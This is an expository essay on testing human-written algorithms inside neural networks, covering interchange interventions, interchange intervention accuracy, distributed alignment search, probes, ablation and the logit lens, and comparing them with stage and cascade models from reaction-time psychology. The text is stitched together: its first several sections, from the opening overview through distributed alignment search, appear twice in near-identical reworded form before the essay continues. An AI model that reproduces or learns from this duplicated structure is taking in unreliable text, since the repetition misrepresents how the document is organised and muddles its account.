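# The assumption of discrete, ordered steps in human-written hypotheses about neural networks

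## How a written algorithm is tested inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. People design the training procedure but don't write the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. In one common method, a researcher picks a task, writes down an algorithm a person might use for it (usually one with a few intermediate values, computed in order), and tests whether the network goes through the same steps. This aim is older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), compares current work with studies from the 1990s that described recurrent networks, an older design, as finite-state machines.

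### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and predicts the next token. If every digit and symbol is its own token, the prompt "2+3+4=" fills six positions. The model first represents the token at each position as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, then modifies these vectors.

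Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head draws only on the current position and earlier ones. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the position's vector and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. In the addition prompt, the network cannot compute the sum of 2 and 3 at the position of the "2" or the first plus sign, because no information about the "3" reaches those positions.

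Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that at any position

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)},$$

where $r^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is simply the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and it has anywhere from a few hundred dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The individual entries of the vector also have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the quantity one is looking for to sit in entry number 212. After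 the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token.

### The algorithm as a causal model

To test an algorithm against a network, one first has to write it as a causal model, a form that allows "what if" questions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. Inputs are variables that depend on no others, outputs are variables that no others depend on, and the rest are intermediate.

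The standard toy case, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used to introduce the method, is the addition of three digits. A person might add the first two and then add the third:

$$P = X + Y, \qquad S = P + Z.$$

Here X, Y and Z are inputs between 0 and 9, P is an intermediate variable between 0 and 18, and S is the answer. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a chosen value. If an intervention sets P to 6 while Z is 4, the model returns 10, whatever X and Y are.

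Other causal models do the same job. One could compute Q = Y + Z first and then X + Q, or add all three digits in a single step with no intermediate variable at all. Every one of these gives the right answer to every prompt, so a network's accuracy on addition is no help in choosing between them. They differ only in what happens when someone reaches in and changes a value halfway. (Writing P as a single box also assumes a good deal about the network: that P takes separate values, that some layer finishes it, that the second addition starts from the finished value, and that X and Y affect the answer only through it.)

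### Swapping the sum

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network holds P at a location L, such as the residual stream at one position after a particular layer. The network normally answers 9 to the base prompt, "2+3+4", and 12 to the source prompt, "5+1+6". The experimenter runs the source prompt and records the activity at L, then runs the base prompt, overwrites the activity at L with the recording, and lets the remaining layers finish. The same swap in the algorithm changes P from 5 to 6 and leaves Z at 4, so the algorithm predicts 10.

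This is an interchange intervention, and the value of the prediction lies in its being neither prompt's own answer. A swap that did nothing would leave 9. A swap that carried over the entire source computation would give 12. To get 10, the network has to combine a quantity from one prompt with a quantity from the other in the way the algorithm lays down, on a computation that no actual prompt produces. Working out what the network would answer if L held something else shows how much one swap can tell:

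| What the swapped activity holds | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
| X only | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Y only | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| Z only | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
| Y + Z | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| The full sum | 12 |
| X + Y | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| X and Y side by side, not yet added | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 |

This pair of prompts does not distinguish all of these cases. An answer of 9 fits both an irrelevant location and one that holds Y + Z, and an answer of 12 fits both X alone and the full sum. With 1+5+8 as the source prompt, the answer is 9 for an irrelevant location, 15 for Y + Z, 8 for X alone and 14 for the full sum, while the algorithm still predicts 10. No choice of prompts can distinguish the last two rows, because swapping X and Y together always has the same effect as swapping their sum. Telling them apart requires another kind of check, described below.

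So experimenters run many pairs and count. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = \mathcal{A}_{P \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\,\big].$$

The subscript $L \leftarrow s_i$ means that the network $\mathcal{N}$ processes base prompt $b_i$ with the activity at L taken from source prompt $s_i$. The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ runs with the matching swap of P, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. When base and source are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. When they differ, IIA is stricter than accuracy. According to a blog post by the Stanford AI Lab, a network can be right on every ordinary input and still have a low IIA.

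Three single digits allow 1,000 prompts and a million ordered pairs. If the network agreed with the algorithm on every pair, and also passed the corresponding test for the location where it holds Z, the algorithm would be an exact abstraction of the network in the sense of Geiger and colleagues. Real networks rarely agree on every pair, so researchers report the fraction on which they do and need a baseline to interpret it. For uniformly random digits, two prompts have the same X + Y about 6.7% of the time, and on those pairs the algorithm predicts the base prompt's own answer. Swapping an irrelevant location leaves that answer unchanged, so it would still score 0.067. A location that carried over the whole source answer would score 0.1, since it agrees whenever the two third digits match. On a task with only two possible answers, guessing gets about half the swaps right, so an IIA of 0.6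 is very weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

"Activation patching" usually means the same physical operation as an interchange intervention, replacing part of the activity on one input with activity recorded on another, but Geiger and colleagues (2025) list authors who use the term for other manipulations too. An interchange intervention also requires an algorithm that predicts the new answer. Patching without a prediction can show that a location matters to the output, for instance because the swap lowers the probability of "9". With an interchange intervention, researchers can also test whether the answer changes to "10", as the algorithm predicts.

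### Distributed alignment search

Swapping the entire vector at a position is too coarse. After the last layer, the vector at the final position contains everything the answer depends on, so swapping all of it just returns 12. Swapping individual neurons is too fine-grained, because a network may spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical "and" of two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, with two hidden units:

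$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, and it is right on all four inputs. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. If $h_1$ held p, replacing its base value with its source value should change the output to "true". The output stays "false" because the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. However, the two hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Reversing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is "true" as predicted. The first test failed because it swapped only $h_1$, while p corresponds to a combination of both hidden units.

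In a real layer nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training:

1. Choose a place in the network (a layer and usually a token position) and a number of dimensions k for the intermediate variable. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.
2. Make a set of base and source prompts and label each pair with the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap, such as 10 for the pair above.
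3. Start from an arbitrary rotation matrix R. For each pair, rotate both recorded vectors, replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back. In symbols, $h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$, where D is a diagonal matrix with k ones that picks out the swapped coordinates.
4. Let the later layers run on $h'$, measure how far the output is from the label, and adjust R by gradient descent to shrink the difference.
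5. Compute IIA on pairs that played no part in the training, then repeat for other layers and other values of k.

The held-out pairs in step 5 matter because the search can adjust so many numbers, about 45,000 when it picks 64 directions out of a layer with 768 dimensions, the width of the BERT language model that Geiger and colleagues analysed. Their tables give IIA on the training pairs, from the best of three runs, so those scores measure how well a rotation can fit more than how well it works on new inputs.

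As a control, the paper applied DAS to networks with random weights, which perform at chance, to test whether a rotation could make even these behave like the algorithm. In small networks it could not, but IIA began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The paper presents this as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure, which seems fair for the small networks. For very wide layers, I think a high IIA is meaningful only when compared with the IIA of an untrained network of the same width.

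## How a written algorithm is tested inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. People design a network's training procedure but don't write the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. In one common method, a researcher picks a task, writes down an algorithm that a person might use for it (usually one with a few intermediate values, computed in order), and then tests whether the network goes through the same steps. The goal of explaining networks this way predates today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares current work with studies from the 1990s that described recurrent networks, an older design, as finite-state machines.

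### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and predicts the next token. If every digit and symbol is its own token, the prompt "2+3+4=" fills six positions. The model first represents the token at each position as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then modifies these vectors. GPT-3 had 96 layers.

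Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as drawing only on the current and earlier positions. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. In the addition prompt, no information about the "3" can therefore reach the position of the "2" or the first plus sign, so the network cannot compute the sum of 2 and 3 at either position.

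Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that at any position

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)},$$

where $r^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is simply the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and it has anywhere from a few hundred dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The individual entries of the vector also have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the quantity one is looking for to sit in entry number 212. After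 the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token.

### The algorithm as a causal model

To test an algorithm against a network, one first has to write it as a causal model, a form that allows "what if" questions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. Variables that depend on nothing else are inputs, variables that nothing else depends on are outputs, and the rest are intermediate.

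The standard toy case, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used to introduce the method, is the addition of three digits. A person might add the first two and then add the third:

$$P = X + Y, \qquad S = P + Z.$$

Here X, Y and Z are inputs between 0 and 9, P is an intermediate variable between 0 and 18, and S is the answer. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a chosen value. For example, setting P to 6 while Z is 4 makes the model return 10, whatever X and Y are.

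Other causal models do the same job. One could compute Q = Y + Z first and then X + Q, or add all three digits in a single step with no intermediate variable at all. Every one of these gives the right answer to every prompt, so a network's accuracy on addition is no help in choosing between them. They differ only in what happens when someone reaches in and changes a value halfway. (Writing P as a single box also assumes a good deal about the network: that P takes separate values, that some layer finishes it, that the second addition starts from the finished value, and that X and Y affect the answer only through it.)

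### Swapping the sum

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores P, the sum of the first two numbers, at a place L, such as the residual stream at one position after a particular layer. The base prompt is "2+3+4", which the network normally answers with 9, and the source prompt is "5+1+6", which it answers with 12. The experimenter runs the source prompt and records the activity at L, then runs the base prompt, overwrites the activity at L with the recording, and lets the remaining layers finish. The same swap in the algorithm changes P from 5 to 6 and leaves Z, the third number, at 4, so the network should answer 10 if the hypothesis is correct.

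This is an interchange intervention, and the prediction is informative because 10 is neither prompt's own answer. A swap that did nothing would leave 9. A swap that carried over the entire source computation would give 12. To get 10, the network has to combine a quantity from one prompt with a quantity from the other in the way the algorithm lays down. Working out what the network would answer if L held something else shows how much one swap can tell:

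| What the swapped activity holds | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
| X only | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Y only | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| Z only | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
| Y + Z | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| The full sum | 12 |
| X + Y | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| X and Y side by side, not yet added | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 |

This pair of prompts does not distinguish some of these cases. An answer of 9 fits both an irrelevant location and one that holds Y + Z, and an answer of 12 fits both a location that holds X alone and one that holds the full sum. The source prompt 1+5+8 separates them. An irrelevant location then gives 9, Y + Z gives 15, X alone gives 8 and the full sum gives 14, while the algorithm's prediction is still 10. No choice of prompts can distinguish the bottom two rows, because swapping X and Y together always has the same effect as swapping their sum.

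Experimenters therefore run many pairs and count. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = \mathcal{A}_{P \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\,\big].$$

The subscript $L \leftarrow s_i$ means that the network $\mathcal{N}$ processes base prompt $b_i$ with the activity at L taken from source prompt $s_i$. The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ likewise processes $b_i$ with the value of P taken from $s_i$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. When base and source are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing, so IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. When the prompts differ, IIA is the stricter measure. According to a blog post by the Stanford AI Lab, a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and imperfect IIA.

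Three single digits allow 1,000 prompts and a million ordered pairs. If the network agreed with the algorithm on all of them, and also passed the corresponding test for the location where it holds Z, the algorithm would be an exact abstraction of the network in the sense of the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues. Trained networks rarely agree on every pair in complex tasks, so people report the fraction that agree (IIA), which needs a baseline. For uniformly random digits, two prompts have the same X + Y about 6.7% of the time, and on those pairs the algorithm predicts the base prompt's own answer. An irrelevant location would therefore score 0.067. A location that carried over the whole source answer would score 0.1, since it agrees whenever the two third digits match. On a task with only two possible answers, guessing gets about half the swaps right, so an IIA of 0.6 is very little evidence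 for the algorithm.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for these experiments. "Activation patching" usually means the same physical operation as an interchange intervention, replacing part of the activity on one input with activity recorded on another, but Geiger and colleagues (2025) list authors who also use the term for other manipulations. The two are usefully distinguished by whether an algorithm supplies a predicted answer. Patching without a prediction can show that a location matters to the output, for instance because the swap lowers the probability of "9". In an interchange intervention, the algorithm also specifies that "10" should replace "9".

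### Distributed alignment search

Swapping the entire vector at a position is too coarse. After the last layer, the vector at the final position contains everything the answer depends on, so a full swap there returns 12. Swapping individual neurons is too narrow, because a network may spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical "and" of two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, with two hidden units:

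$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, and it is right on all four inputs. In this test, the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. If $h_1$ held p, replacing its base value with its source value should change the answer to "true", but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The test fails only because the two hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so p does not lie along the $h_1$ axis. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is "true" as predicted.

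In a real layer nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training:

1. Choose a place in the network (a layer and usually a token position) and a number of dimensions k for the intermediate variable. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.
2. Make a set of base and source prompts and label each pair with the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap, such as 10 for the pair above.
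3. Start from an arbitrary rotation matrix R. For each pair, rotate both recorded vectors, replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back. In symbols, $h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$, where D is a diagonal matrix with k ones that picks out the swapped coordinates.
4. Let the later layers run on $h'$, measure how far the output is from the label, and adjust R by gradient descent to shrink the difference.
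5. Compute IIA on pairs that played no part in the training, then repeat for other layers and other values of k.

The held-out pairs in step 5 matter because the search can adjust many numbers to fit the training pairs. Choosing 64 directions in a layer with 768 dimensions, the width of the BERT language model that Geiger and colleagues analysed in 2023, involves about 45,000 adjustable numbers. The IIA scores in their tables come from the training pairs, using the best of three runs, so they measure how well a rotation can fit those pairs more than how well it works on new inputs.

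As a control, the paper applied DAS to networks with random weights, which perform at chance, to see whether a rotation could make even these behave like the algorithm. None did in small networks, but IIA began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The paper presents this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, which seems fair for the small networks. In very wide layers, though, a high IIA is informative only when compared with that of an untrained network of the same width.

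The same paper offers a partial remedy for the cases in the bottom two rows of the table. After DAS has found a subspace that behaves like the intermediate variable, a second rotation is learned inside that subspace to isolate a part that holds just one of the inputs. If swapping that part has the effect that swapping X alone should have, the subspace held the separate inputs and the network had not yet added them. In BERT, a variable that had looked like a relation between two words could be split this way into the identities of the two words.

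### Probes, ablation and the logit lens

An interchange intervention needs a complete algorithm and a guess about where to look. Three simpler tools need less, and each shows less.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a network's activity. One could record the vector at some position for thousands of addition prompts, fit a linear regression that predicts X + Y from it, and repeat this at every layer. If the regression does well on new prompts, the vector contains enough information to recover X + Y, but the network may not have computed the sum. Suppose a layer holds X along one direction and Y along another, and the network never adds them. The regression can do the addition itself by putting a weight of one on each. A value can also be present without affecting anything downstream. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues construct a network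 in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role. A probe also needs labels chosen in advance, which may have little to do with how the model does its own task, according to course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group. A failed probe doesn't prove that a value is absent, since a linear regression will miss a value that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Probes are still a sensible way to decide where to try a swap, because they take little compute.

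Ablation tests whether a network uses a component. The experimenter removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero, replacing it with its average over many inputs, adding noise, or substituting its value from an unrelated input, and then measures how much performance drops. If averaging out the activity at L ruins three-number addition, the network needed something at L, which might have been P, X, or a signal that the prompt is an addition problem. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ablation can determine whether a network uses a concept but does not characterise how. A result with no drop in performance is also ambiguous, because another component may carry the same information.

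The logit lens applies the final unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's real output, from any layer $\ell$ onward, as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at that layer, $F_{\ell'}$ is what each later layer adds, LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. In effect it ablates every remaining layer at once. On "2+3+4=" one might see "5" as the top token in the middle layers and "9" near the end, with no training and no labels, which makes the lens an attractive way to look for intermediate steps.

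Such a "5" would only be a sign that the value is present in a readable form. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the lens to look for intermediate states but does not treat its output as evidence of a causal role, so it pairs the lens with interventions. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, so the absence of a "5" would not show that the value is unused.

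Much of the plain lens's error comes from assuming that middle layers use the same format as the last one. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave poor results on several model families, and that on BLOOM and a small OPT model its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens learns a separate linear correction for each layer, trained to match the model's own final prediction. Because of that training target, it may miss an intermediate value, such as a "5" that the model holds on the way to "9". In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers was 0.05 to 0.08 with the plain lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned one. In one worked example, the first visible sign of the computation appeared six layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the plain lens in the same model.

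## What a step-by-step algorithm assumes about a network

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues based the two-step algorithm for adding three numbers on what a person might do, not on studying a network. They also recommend linguistics and cognitive science as sources of candidate algorithms. In their larger experiment, they tested networks that judge how two sentences relate, and took their candidate algorithm from natural logic, a theory of inference. The algorithm compares the matching phrases of the two sentences and combines the results in a tree. The same procedure had produced the correct labels in the dataset, so it was one way of doing the task, but nobody had designed the networks to follow it.

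In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three questions about a system: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. In three-digit addition, the system computes S = X + Y + Z. The answer to the third question is in the network's weights and activity, all of which a researcher can read. Whether the network uses an intermediate sum P is a question about the procedure, which Marr called the algorithmic level. Geiger and colleagues (2025) place the hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability at this level. Analysing the task shows only what the system computes, so the researcher fills in the procedure with something that makes sense to a person.

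### Four assumptions and their predictions

Take the two-step algorithm again, with P at a location L in the network and the base prompt "2+3+4". A claim that the network carries out this algorithm usually combines four assumptions, any of which could be false while the others hold.

The assumption of discrete values is that P holds one of a set of separate values, here the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and that later computation depends only on which value it holds. Prompts that begin with 2+3, 1+4 and 0+5 should then be interchangeable at L, so swapping the activity from one to another should leave the probabilities of all the possible answers almost unchanged. Activity for 2+3 that partly supports 4, 5 and 6 at once would contradict the assumption if the probabilities of 8, 9 and 10 rose and fell with the strength of that support. Interchange intervention accuracy detects this poorly because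 it counts only the top answer, so a network that gives 60% to "9" and 40% to "10" scores the same as one that gives 99% to "9".

Definite completion means that P is absent before some layer and complete after it. If an experimenter swaps the activity at L after each layer in turn, IIA should start at the baseline level found by swapping an irrelevant location, jump to nearly 1 at a single layer, and stay there until the network has used the sum. A climb through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four layers would count against the assumption if two conditions are met. First, the swapped part must not hold X and Y side by side, because swaps cannot distinguish that pair from P. Second, the climb must appear on individual prompts. If the network finished easy sums at layer 5 and harder ones at layer 9, each in a single jump, the average over prompts would still rise gradually.

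Fixed order means that the second addition starts from the finished value of P, so no layer before P is complete should hold a quantity that combines Z with X or Y and affects the answer. A location that behaves like Y + Z under swaps before P is complete would contradict fixed order. So would an early estimate of the whole answer, such as "somewhere between 8 and 11", that later layers refine. Fixed order is separate from definite completion, since P could build up gradually over five layers and the second addition could start only after the fifth.

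The last assumption, sole route, is that X and Y affect the answer only through P. Once the activity at L is fixed to a recording from some source prompt s, changing the first two digits should make no difference:

$$\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s}(x, y, z) = \mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s}(x', y', z) \quad \text{for all } x, y, x', y'.$$

For example, the experimenter runs "7+1+4" with the activity at L taken from "2+3+4". The answer should be 9. If the network answers 12, it may have obtained the 7 and the 1 by another path, or L may be the wrong place. A mixed result, in which the swap moves much of the probability to "9" but leaves much of it on "12", is a clearer contradiction because it shows that L affects the answer and that something else also carries the first two digits.

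### What causal abstraction requires

Most of these assumptions come from the people who write the algorithms, not from the theory behind the tests. In the 2025 definition by Geiger and colleagues, a variable can have any non-empty range of values, including the real numbers. The definition doesn't mention an order of steps either. One variable comes before another only if changing it can change the other while everything else stays fixed. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of variables have no order. The 2021 addition algorithm has such a pair, because copying Z into its own variable and doing the first addition don't depend on each other. The theory also allows cycles. Geiger and colleagues turn bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items in a list, into a cyclic model whose solutions are the sorted lists.

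Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a case that is small enough to follow by hand. The algorithm is a circuit with four binary inputs. One gate outputs $B_1 = 1$ if the first two inputs are equal, another outputs $B_2 = 1$ if the last two are equal, and a final gate checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ match. The network has two hidden layers of four units each, all with real-valued activity. Two units in its first hidden layer compute

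$$H_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad H_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

If the first two inputs are equal, both units are at 0. If they differ, one unit is at 1 and the other at 0. So $B_1$ corresponds to the pair of units and is 1 when both units have the same value. The circuit is an exact abstraction of this network, although each intermediate variable covers two neurons, the two gates work in parallel, and nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer. The activity patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) also both count as $B_1 = 0$. The researchers get separate values by grouping the activity this way, and the grouping is legitimate because the rest of the network responds to both patterns in the same way.

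The network's wiring need not match the algorithm's arrows. The 2021 paper points out that every unit in a fully connected network may depend on every input, while a much sparser causal model still describes the network correctly. In the addition example, activity at L may depend on Z and even correlate with it, as long as swapping L doesn't carry Z into the answer.

One can even write a gradual process as a causal model. Suppose that the network builds the sum over several layers, each closing a fraction g of the remaining gap:

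$$P_{\ell+1} = P_\ell + g\,(X + Y - P_\ell).$$

With g = 0.5 and X + Y = 5, the values are 0, 2.5, 3.75, 4.375 and so on, so no layer finishes computing P. Adding direct arrows from X and Y to the answer would also remove the assumption that they affect it only through P. Interchange interventions can test such a model in the same way they test the two-step algorithm. A failed test of the two-step algorithm is therefore evidence against that algorithm at the locations tested, not against the theory of causal abstraction.

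If any algorithm and any mapping from activity to variables were allowed, almost every network would implement almost every algorithm. Philosophers raised this problem decades ago against early accounts of what it means for a physical system to compute, and Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that loose mappings permit too many claims about what a network represents. A very detailed model can also match a network without making it easier to understand, since the network is trivially an abstraction of itself. The two-step algorithm is worth testing because it is short and a test could easily show it to be wrong.

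### Why a transformer need not work in steps

A person adding three numbers has good reasons to work in steps. Working memory is small, so a running total is easier to hold than three separate numbers, and they can write the total down and check it. These reasons mostly don't apply to a single pass through a transformer.

Every prompt goes through the same number of layers, however hard it is. Adding a hundred numbers one at a time takes 99 additions, so at one addition per layer, GPT-3 would run out of its 96 layers before finishing. Combining the numbers in parallel would take far fewer layers. When there are only three numbers to add, the model has many more layers than steps, and the architecture does not require any single layer to complete the first addition.

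The residual stream makes partial results easy to use. Several layers can each contribute part of a sum, and the layers in between can read the total so far. The digits also remain available after the network has computed P. A late attention head can still read the "2" at its original position, so the network can easily implement a direct path from X to the answer.

Training doesn't directly favour steps either. The standard loss for a prompt, $-\log p(\text{correct token})$, has no term for P. Two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if only one of them represents the sum of the first two numbers. Gradient descent adjusts all the layers together and will strengthen a rough estimate of the answer in an early layer if that helps the final prediction.

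A network may still compute in steps, and doing so can take less capacity than memorising every answer. A table of all sums of three digits would need 1,000 entries. With P, the network needs 100 entries for the first addition and 190 for the second, 290 in all, and it can reuse the first 100 for sums of two digits. Limited capacity could therefore push a network towards an intermediate value even though the loss has no term for one. The four assumptions concern the computation between one token and the next, so they don't apply in the same way to working that a model writes out. If it prints "2+3=5" before continuing, the "5" is discrete and complete because it is a token.

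### Stages and cascades in psychology

Psychologists had much the same dispute about people, with far less access to the system. *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) explains that psychologists usually had only two measurements, how long a person took to respond and whether the response was right. In the 1860s F. C. Donders tried to time a mental process by taking the response time for a task that needed it and subtracting the response time for a task that did not. This works only if adding a process leaves all the others unchanged. Estimates from different laboratories often disagreed, and the method fell out of favour after Oswald Külpe's critique of 1893.

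Saul Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) revived the programme without requiring experimenters to add or remove whole processes. Suppose a response takes time $T = T_1 + T_2$, where the second stage starts when the first one ends. If one change to the task lengthens the first stage by 50 milliseconds and another lengthens the second by 60, making both changes should add 110. If both changes affect the same stage, their joint effect will probably be larger or smaller than the sum. Sternberg therefore took additive effects as evidence of separate stages and interacting effects as evidence of a shared one. In his memory experiments, the visual quality of the display, the length of the memorised list and the probability of each response had additive effects, which suggested one stage for encoding the stimulus, one for searching memory and one for choosing a response.

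According to Meyer and colleagues, this reasoning holds only if stages don't overlap in time, each stage passes on an all-or-none result whose quality doesn't depend on how long the stage took, and some experimental changes affect one stage and not another. The first two conditions are close to the assumptions of fixed order, definite completion and discrete values.

In 1979 McClelland worked out what happens without them. In his cascade model, every process runs continuously and passes on partial output as it becomes available. The simplest equation for such a chain is

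$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = k_i\,(a_{i-1} - a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of process i and $k_i$ is the rate at which it follows the process before it. All the processes start moving at once, and none ever finishes. A change to the task can alter the rate of a process or the level at which its output eventually settles.

This chain can produce the same pattern of reaction times as separate stages, which is a problem for Sternberg's method. In the equation above, each process adds an average lag of $1/k_i$ to the total. Suppose two processes have lags of 100 and 200 milliseconds, a dim display raises the first lag to 150, and a second change raises the other to 260. The total is 300 with neither change, 350 with only the dim display, 360 with only the second change, and 410 with both, the same as for two stages of those lengths. The match in reaction times is approximate, because a response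 that occurs when activation crosses a threshold doesn't fall exactly at the average lag. McClelland found that under the cascade model, changes to the rates of two different processes should have additive effects, and changes to the rate of the same process should tend to interact. Meyer and colleagues note that the model can also produce interactions between changes that affect different processes, so neither of Sternberg's inferences was reliable.

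Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, answered that additivity supports the existence of stages but does not imply it. He added that in every successful rival model so far, additivity still came from distinct processes, each changed by its own factor. On this view, the data are good evidence of separate processes but weaker evidence that one waits for another. That seems right, and it also applies to networks, where finding two separable quantities inside a model does not show that the model computes them one after the other.

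Average reaction times alone were not enough to tell the models apart. In 1993 Roberts and Sternberg set out further tests, including a summation test for stages whose durations are independent of each other. The test adds a reaction time with neither change to one with both changes, and a reaction time with only the first change to one with only the second. Over many trials, the two kinds of total should have the same distribution, because each contains the same four stage durations. Sternberg reports that by using variance as well as means, he and Roberts could discriminate between stages, a version of the cascade model and a third alternative in five sets of data. The comparison relied partly on the added assumption of independence.

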